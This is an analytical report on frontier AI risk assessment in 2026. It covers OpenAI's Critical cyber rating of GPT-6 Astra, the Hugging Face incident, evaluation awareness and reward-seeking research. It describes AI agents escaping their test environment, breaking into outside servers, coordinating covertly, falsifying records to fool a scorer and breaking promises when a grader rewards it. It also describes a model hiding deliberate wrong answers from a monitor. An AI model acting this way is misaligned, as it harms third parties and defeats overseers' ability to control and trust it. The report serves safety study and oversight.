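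The critique is right about the main table of thresholds, but the framework contains a partial remedy elsewhere. OpenAI says it may require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that reaches High or Critical in a tracked category, though it lists this only as a "potential response" under long-range autonomy. There is some logic to using cybersecurity as the trigger, because a model that could break out of its test environment or disable its monitors would weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. The cyber threshold therefore covers much of what a loss-of-control threshold would cover.

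In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 78% of a set of tasks based on 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research, some of which had taken experienced staff days to fix. OpenAI judged this to be below its indicative threshold for High in AI self-improvement. By November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was also at Critical for cybersecurity, which already required OpenAI to guard against misalignment. That rule would not have applied to a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking.

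On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, it said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. The tracked categories had not changed by November 17, when it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

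### How OpenAI judged Astra

In less than four weeks, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra to finding that the model had it. It announced the finding in *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1 and published most of the evidence in the system card two days later.

One of the main automated tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, and checks how far it can turn each one into an attack. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI treated this score with caution because Astra might have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one instead.

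The company therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still gained control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and with far less computation. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

The most persuasive evidence came from tests supervised by OpenAI's own security experts. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel (its core), some standard tools, and the goal of breaking in. They could stop the model for safety reasons and check its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official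 release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control in less than 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found a similar jump in ability. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

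There is strong evidence that Astra could work without human help, but weaker evidence that it could do so against "many hardened real-world critical systems", as the threshold requires, because OpenAI describes expert tests on only one browser and one operating system. A strict assessor could have placed Astra just below the threshold. OpenAI cautiously treated Astra as over it, as is its practice when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

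The rating hurt OpenAI by causing delays and tighter limits on access. But the company could also benefit from a reputation for cyber skill. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of AI for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI therefore had mixed incentives around a high rating, which makes the outside evidence from Irregular more valuable.

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough for release. To limit misuse, it trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers check the model's output as it is generated and can block it, and the company restricts or bans accounts that look dangerous.

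OpenAI also ran automated searches for new jailbreaks, part of which used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. The searches found new ways to get help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. Four private firms also tested the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

The most important restriction is on who can use Astra's cyber abilities. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. The dangerous ability is therefore still in the model, and the remaining risk depends on how well OpenAI checks its users and whether attackers can take over a trusted account. At launch, only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced functions.

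To protect against the model itself, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and required alignment tests before staff could use Astra widely. It also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The company estimated that monitoring in its research systems added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. OpenAI acknowledges that harm could happen before the customer monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent's work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards may also halt legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity.

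It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule for Critical models. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The company paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back its largest run until August 28, but it continued smaller-scale work. It released Astra on September 3 under the 2025 thresholds.

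OpenAI has published a long list of the safeguards it chose and says a more detailed internal report informed the decision. But outsiders can't check whether those safeguards were enough against a Critical standard written before the decision, because they don't have one.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's voluntary policy had no cyber threshold when its Claude Mythos Preview similarly found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Under OpenAI's tiers, that finding would be strong evidence of at least Tier 2 if the model could also exploit the vulnerabilities. To establish Tier 3, an assessor would also need to know how many of them the model turned into working exploits, how well defended the systems were and how much people helped.

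The voluntary policy did not make any decision depend on those questions. A company can respond to a dangerous capability without having a threshold for it, as Anthropic did with its June proposal for testing. But outsiders then have no earlier promise to compare with the company's actions.

### Three thresholds for misalignment

Anthropic and Google DeepMind approach loss of control differently from OpenAI, whose tiers depend heavily on whether a model can get past its monitors. Anthropic bases its threshold on the lasting damage that sabotage could do, which depends on the model's access as well as its skill. A very stealthy model that only writes advertisements would probably not meet the threshold.

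Google DeepMind puts more weight on how it intends to use the model. It also considers what the model tends to do, which OpenAI's tiers mostly leave out.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could reach different conclusions about a model even if they agreed on all the facts. Suppose a company wants a model to edit the code that trains its successors. The model can hide from monitors when told to, but has never done so unprompted. Under OpenAI's tiers, its ability to hide would count against it, and its clean record would not change the tier. Anthropic would need to work out how much lasting damage the model could do through the training code. At Google DeepMind, the planned use would trigger an assessment, and the clean record would count in the model's favour.

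### Words or numbers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation that grades AI developers on safety, criticises qualitative thresholds, and most of these thresholds are qualitative. When a threshold contains words such as "many", "reliably" and "hardened", a company can wait until it has seen the results to decide what they mean. OpenAI interpreted its cyber threshold cautiously in Astra's case, but the wording would not require it to be as cautious if a competitor were about to overtake it.

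OpenAI does use numerical thresholds for a lower level, High, in its biology tests. One test has 322 questions about problems in virology experiments. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 31%, about the score of an expert who does better than 80% of other experts, and Astra scored about 56%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests for High, so OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

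The company does not rely on such scores alone because they measure only proxies for the real danger. They also go out of date quickly. OpenAI has retired its older tests for High cyber capability because models had come close to the maximum score. Some tests have flaws that nobody notices at first. In one biology test, the model had to pick out working proteins without knowing how many there were, but some versions of the model worked out that there was only one because a variable name contained "single_true". Choosing a cut-off can also be hard. For three new biology tests, OpenAI based its preliminary thresholds partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

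These are good reasons to let people overrule a score, but weaker reasons not to publish one. The system card gives no score for the Critical cyber finding. OpenAI could state in advance how many systems a model must break into, which protections those systems must have, and how much human help is allowed. Assessors could still depart from the result, but they would have to explain why.

Loss of control is harder to quantify in this way. A company could set a maximum share of hidden actions that its monitors may miss. But to measure the share missed, OpenAI had to tell Astra to hide its actions, so the result does not measure how often Astra would hide them without being told to.

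## When a model attacks without being told to

About seven weeks before OpenAI rated Astra, other OpenAI models got out of the test environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The harm was a cyberattack, but nobody had told the models to attack the company, so the case doesn't fit neatly under either cyber misuse or loss of control.

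OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' part in the attack in a notice dated July 21. ABC News later dated the disclosure to August, perhaps because OpenAI published its full findings on August 26.

### The test and the break-in

ExploitGym tests how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Each agent has to break into an assigned program through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. It ran the agents on isolated virtual machines without direct internet access, though they could install approved software through an internal service.

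Many of the tasks may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on tasks like these began looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research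 model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

Most of the agents were looking for clues at Hugging Face about how to fool an automated scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task, but they assumed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer actually checked only the answer, so they could have received full marks days earlier without attacking anyone.

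Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines, according to OpenAI's technical report. They went from a first foothold to that level of control in less than 13 hours. They also used other people's accounts on four outside services. A week later, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

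The damage was small compared with the access the agents gained. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but found no sign of tampering with its public models or software. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to hacking tests. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

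### How the companies found it

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, with the help of AI-based monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) of July 16 described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose model had carried it out. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. This slowed the staff down, and they had to switch to a model they could run on their own machines. OpenAI had turned off similar safeguards for the attacking agents.

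On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert about later activity inside OpenAI led its staff to the ExploitGym agents. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the next day, though no law required it to, as Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026).

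By then the attack had been over for a week, and OpenAI had not knowingly stopped it. Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the others the next day.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing much the same, but the on-call team said the run did not have to stop. In early July, agents overloaded the internal software service, and OpenAI discovered they had taken administrator control of it. The company fixed the holes it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on July 7.

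After July 20, OpenAI shut down ExploitGym, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It also paused any research-cluster work that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each project before letting it resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the longer delay to its largest run applied to models intended for release.

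According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety. But the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it also cited Astra's possible Critical cyber rating, so it is hard to say how much development OpenAI would have paused because of the incident alone.

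### Cyberattack or misalignment

OpenAI's description of the incident changed over five weeks. In July, it called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said the main lesson was that security and safety must keep up with capability. On August 18, it cited the attack and the Astra finding as two signs of growing risk. By August 26, it was calling the attack a "warning shot" about loss of control. It blamed several kinds of misalignment: cheating to score well, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. The change probably reflects better evidence, since by then OpenAI had studied the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

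Amodei treats the incident as misalignment that did little harm only because the agents were not capable enough. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that agents may attack strangers' systems unprompted, but much weaker evidence for his timeline, which depends on his forecast of AI progress.

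Amodei's reading and OpenAI's pairing are compatible, because the attack required both a bad propensity and a strong capability. The propensity to cheat was already present about a decade ago, when an AI agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Cheating of that kind is harmless in a game, but it led to a break-in once models could find unknown flaws in other companies' software, the sort of ability that OpenAI's cyber thresholds measure.

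Outside experts disagreed about whether the agents had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said they had not, because they did what OpenAI asked and simply cheated (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" fitted if it meant clearly unintended behaviour rather than malicious goals.

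Hobbhahn's view fits the evidence better. OpenAI told each agent to use only the intended flaw, so attacking Hugging Face went against its instructions. Many agents also went beyond trying to pass their own test. Some knowingly risked failing it to gather information for what they called the "collective", and others pressed reluctant agents to do the same.

Under Google DeepMind's definition, the attack was misalignment only if the agents knew their developer did not intend it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI didn't know it was hacking. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But Hugging Face was inferring this from records of what the agents did.

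Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and found that many had recognized the activity was unauthorized. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided the activity was malicious and refused to take part. However, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack joined in. The investigators found only a handful that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

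The investigators checked what the agents knew in only 10 to 30 transcripts. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. The quoted reasoning is strong evidence that some agents knew they were out of bounds, but the exact proportions are less certain.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts they studied. These were small experiments aimed at fooling the automated scorer, and the researchers found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. ABC News went further than this evidence when it reported that the agents tried to deceive human monitors. Still, an agent that can falsify its records to fool a scorer could use the same skill against its overseers.

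OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes a model evading its developer's controls, which these agents did repeatedly. OpenAI could still shut them down, and began doing so soon after the July 19 alert. The off switch worked, but nobody knew to use it in time, a problem Wiener foresaw. The loss of control was also partly passive, because people saw some of the warning signs and let the work continue.

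### The safeguards that OpenAI had turned off

Some observers say the incident reveals little about AI in normal use because OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards. ThreatDown, a security vendor's blog, says this choice was "exactly what made the incident possible". OpenAI's later tests partly support the objection. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Ordinary customers therefore probably face much less risk than the incident alone suggests.

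Turning off the classifiers let the agents hack, which the test required, but it did not give them a new target, so it does not explain why they went after Hugging Face. An agent had done something similar in training, on a task unrelated to hacking. On May 8, it had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open, and it tried to break into the internal software service to reach them. OpenAI found that this sort of cheating became more common during one training run and that the training then rewarded it.

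Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. As a rough illustration, if a hundredth as many agents had joined the message board, about 12 would still have joined, and only one was needed to start it.

Developers will also keep testing models with safeguards off, so powerful models will keep going through a stage with fewer safeguards than the public version. Although the objection is a good reason to worry less about ChatGPT's customers, it also gives us reason to worry more about what happens inside AI companies before release.

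### Other intrusions that nobody ordered

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The search covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

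The Anthropic cases look more like mistakes than the OpenAI case does. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise. ABC News reported that in the Anthropic and Meta incidents, people had given the models internet access, either on purpose or by accident. If Claude did misidentify the systems as fair targets, better test design would do more to prevent a repeat than training it to be more honest.

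Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. An outside testing company had set up its test wrongly and left the model with internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

By July 28, OpenAI's own review had found that models in other tests had used login details exposed on the internet to get into a few accounts on outside services. It had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

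### Who has to fix it, and how

Whether an attack is misuse or loss of control matters mainly to the developer, because it determines which team has to act. Hugging Face had to close the same holes and replace the same credentials after a runaway test as it would have after a criminal attack. But the developer's usual remedies for misuse, such as vetting customers and banning accounts, would have been useless here because there was no malicious customer.

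If the fault is misalignment, the developer has to change how it trains the model. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken. It is also teaching them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. In the July attack, one agent paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent resumed.

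If the fault is weak containment, the security team has to fix it. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI should probably have found a way to "air gap" the test, or cut it off completely from outside networks. Heidy Khlaaf, who has audited safety systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. A real air gap would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents tried. But developers cannot air-gap an agent that needs the internet for its job, and researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security alone will not prevent similar incidents.

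Monitoring would also have helped. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It later found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this check in hindsight and with improved monitors, so the older ones might have done worse.

OpenAI's staff received an alert on June 27 and let the run continue, which is the best support for Recorded Future's view that the incident was a failure of governance. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That rule might have prevented the whole attack if OpenAI had applied it in June.

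Isolation and a duty to stop suspicious runs were probably the most practical ways to prevent this attack, since neither required OpenAI to understand why the agents misbehaved. Training is harder to fix. Outsiders can check that a company has closed a security hole by trying to get through it, but a model that behaves well in a new test may still misbehave elsewhere.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to training that rewarded cheating, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how it arose in training. METR wants independent investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also suggests removing parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes, which would test OpenAI's explanation directly.

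## Why loss of control is harder to assess

One working attack is enough to show that a model can hack. OpenAI's experts had that proof once GPT-6 Astra broke into the official release of a browser. Showing that people will stay in control of a model is harder, because testers have to rule out failures in conditions they can only partly foresee.

A single incident can prove that a loss-of-control risk exists too, as the Hugging Face attack did by showing that agents will sometimes break into a third party's systems without being told to. But the developer then has to fix the fault and show that it is gone, which again means showing that something will not happen. When a model has a dangerous cyber capability, the developer can instead leave the capability in place and restrict who uses it, as OpenAI did with Astra.

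*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful behaviour. A model may be capable of worse behaviour than the worst that testers find.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 test tasks in which it could evade its overseers, and it never does. If the true chance of failure on each run is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 10,000 runs, that chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If customers then use the model 100 million times, a failure rate at that bound would produce about 30,000 failures.

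The clean record can't distinguish a failure rate of zero from a rate of 1 in 10,000. The true rate could be far lower than 1 in 10,000, and most of the failures might be trivial. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate. To lower that bound to one failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need about 300 million runs without a failure, and would have to start again after any substantial change to the model.

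Testing for dangerous cyber capabilities is much easier than testing for rare loss-of-control failures. Suppose a model produces a working exploit once in every 100 attempts. An attacker can run it several hundred times and use the exploits that work. A tester who runs it 300 times has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, so a modest test will usually reveal a skill that is reliable enough to help an ordinary attacker. In loss of control, a failure rate of one in a million might matter, because companies run agents millions of times and a single failure could do the damage.

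The bound of 3 in 10,000 also requires that the runs be independent, that the testers notice every failure, and that the tests resemble real use. The last condition is the hardest to satisfy.

### Testing what a model tends to do

Testers can push a model as hard as they like when measuring a capability, because a success still shows that the model has it. But pressure weakens a test of propensity, as it did in the blackmail experiment, because the test is meant to show what the model would do without that pressure.

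Propensity also varies with the situation. A model might behave well as a chat assistant but cut corners as a coding agent, so testers have to guess which situations matter. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that capability tests measure what models can do and cannot establish risk on their own. It also reports finding little guidance on how to combine the results with other evidence.

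Two models with similar capabilities can pose different risks. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 400 simulated cases. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful objective and a monitor that read the record afterwards did not detect it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely and Gemini 3 Pro more often. The researchers attribute this to how well each model evaded the monitor. The result therefore doesn't isolate propensity, but a capability score alone would not have shown the difference.

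Developers can avoid the question of propensity while a model is too weak to escape control. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether a model can work out facts about its situation and reason its way around oversight. A model that can't do this would very likely not succeed at scheming, which means knowingly and deceptively pursuing an aim its developer did not intend. The researchers made this argument for the latest Gemini models at the time.

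Developers can no longer argue that a model is unable to evade human control once it passes tests of that ability. Astra, for example, hid most of its deliberate wrong answers from a monitor. For models like this, developers increasingly have to show that the model would not try to evade control.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates the difference. For cyber capabilities, Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with Claude Opus 5 on a series of scored tests, and Mythos 5.1 did substantially better on almost all of them. For alignment, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cyber tests, which were accidents that revealed something its planned tests had not.

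### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, undermines the statistical example because a model that recognises tests may behave differently in them. Suppose the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those because it recognises them. Then only the other 1,000 runs are evidence about ordinary use, so the bound rises to about 3 in 1,000, or 300,000 failures in 100 million uses. If the model recognises every test, the developer has no bound.

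Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of models' ability to tell tests from real use in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the transcripts and answered up to five closed questions about each, such as whether the exchange probably came from a benchmark or from live use.

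The researchers scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Needham and colleagues had found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. The two studies used different transcripts, so the difference in overall scores is weak evidence of a trend. The newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families that Li and colleagues tested, which is stronger evidence.

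These scores measure what models can recognise when asked, which is different from what they consider unprompted. The scores also depend on details of the method. In one experiment, which model produced the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in ratings of real-use transcripts.

Models do, however, say unprompted that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said this rose from 20% to 80% during training. The Singapore Consensus reports that Apollo Research saw so many such remarks when testing Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

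A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos 5.2 using tools that read signals inside the model. In 43% of audit transcripts, the readings suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. LessWrong user cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because readers can't correct for the awareness without knowing whether it made the model behave better or worse, and by how much.

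The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The agents were doing long tasks and came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of what people usually fear.

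Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying only that the agent was in a test made no significant difference. Stating the test's true objective moved the results substantially in one direction, and stating a false objective moved them substantially in the other. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would have obeyed in a real job.

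In a smaller experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence had little effect on the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

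This study took a few days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Its result is compatible with OpenAI's, because the added sentence revealed that it was a test and also hinted at what the test measured. Together, the two studies suggest that a model's beliefs about a test's purpose matter more than whether it knows it is being tested.

Models can behave better or worse in tests than in real use, and the difference can change from one model to the next, so developers cannot simply allow for it with a safety margin. Models can also mistake real life for a test, as Claude apparently did when it broke into three organisations' systems.

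Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for positive findings about cyber capabilities. A model that recognises a cyber test can hide its skill, but a working exploit proves that it has the skill, whether or not it recognised the test.

### When good behaviour is aimed at the grader

A model may also behave well in tests because it has learned that good behaviour earns a high score. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. Researchers call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one act the same way, so more tests of that kind won't tell them apart.

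*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to separate them. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. One copy's documents said that the grader wanted one thing and another authority wanted the opposite. A second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If both copies did what the grader preferred, the model was probably guided by what it believed the grader wanted.

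The researchers used training to give the models a belief about the grader's preference, because a model might have disbelieved a statement in the prompt or recognised it as a test. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it mostly identified the right one. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned towards the grader on three of four tests.

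The first experiments on o3 involved harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The researchers tested which style o3 chose when the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European law. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones, though the increase was clear on some tests and smaller and less certain on others. o3's choices in conflicts between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to anyone's wishes.

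The next experiment made honesty conflict with completing a coding task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. When a late version of o3 had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. When it had learned the reverse, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the training run. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

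In the condition where the grader rewarded honesty, the late version kept its promise in 91% of runs. A tester who saw only that condition would have thought the model fairly honest. The other condition shows that its honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would be rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues also studied models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. In the standard version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, changing the model's belief about the grader shifted its coding style toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the standard version and 15 in the version trained to cheat. Learning to cheat seems to make a model more responsive to the grader in general, though the size of the effect varies widely.

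The o3 versions had no safety training, so these rates are poor estimates of how the o3 that customers used would behave. The study is much better evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking as training continues. Tests of this kind can also mislead. In some transcripts, models recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user because they thought that was the expected answer.

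A model's reason for writing an exploit hardly matters for cyber misuse, because the exploit works equally well for a criminal whether the model wrote it to please its user or to get a high score from a grader.

### No catastrophes to count

Analysts can estimate many cyber risks by breaking an attack into steps, giving each step a probability and combining the results. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works for cyber misuse because the MITRE ATT&CK framework, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, supplies the steps, and decades of intelligence about real attacks help analysts estimate the probabilities.

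The method does not work for loss of control because there is no agreed list of steps, tests of propensity are too immature to supply probabilities, and there have been no past catastrophes. The absence of catastrophes is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose people have used capable agents for three years without a catastrophe. By the same reasoning as in the statistical example, that record is compatible with an average of up to one catastrophe a year, although other evidence may make so high a rate implausible. The early years also become a worse guide to later ones as agents become more capable and more numerous.

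Small incidents such as the Hugging Face attack are useful for learning how control fails, but much less useful for estimating the chance of a disaster, because nobody knows what share of such incidents people will fail to contain. The Singapore Consensus calls the assessment of loss of control "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", although it says researchers can increasingly measure its components, such as a model's ability to copy itself or resist shutdown.

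Researchers also can't safely produce severe loss of control to study it. Huang and colleagues note that people can fully observe loss of control only after it has happened, when it may be too late to restore control. Their own evidence comes from contained simulations. Cyber tests are mostly simulations too, but companies can compare them with real attacks. Victims of those attacks can often recover, as Hugging Face did. Some cyberattacks do permanent harm, especially if they shut down a hospital or leak private records, but the attacker doesn't usually gain the power to stop everyone else from responding.

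### Risks before release and among many agents

For cyber misuse by customers, a model's release is a natural deadline for testing. But a misaligned model can do harm before release, so the developer has to assess it while it is still changing. A good result early in training may not apply later, as the growing gap between o3's two promise-breaking rates shows.

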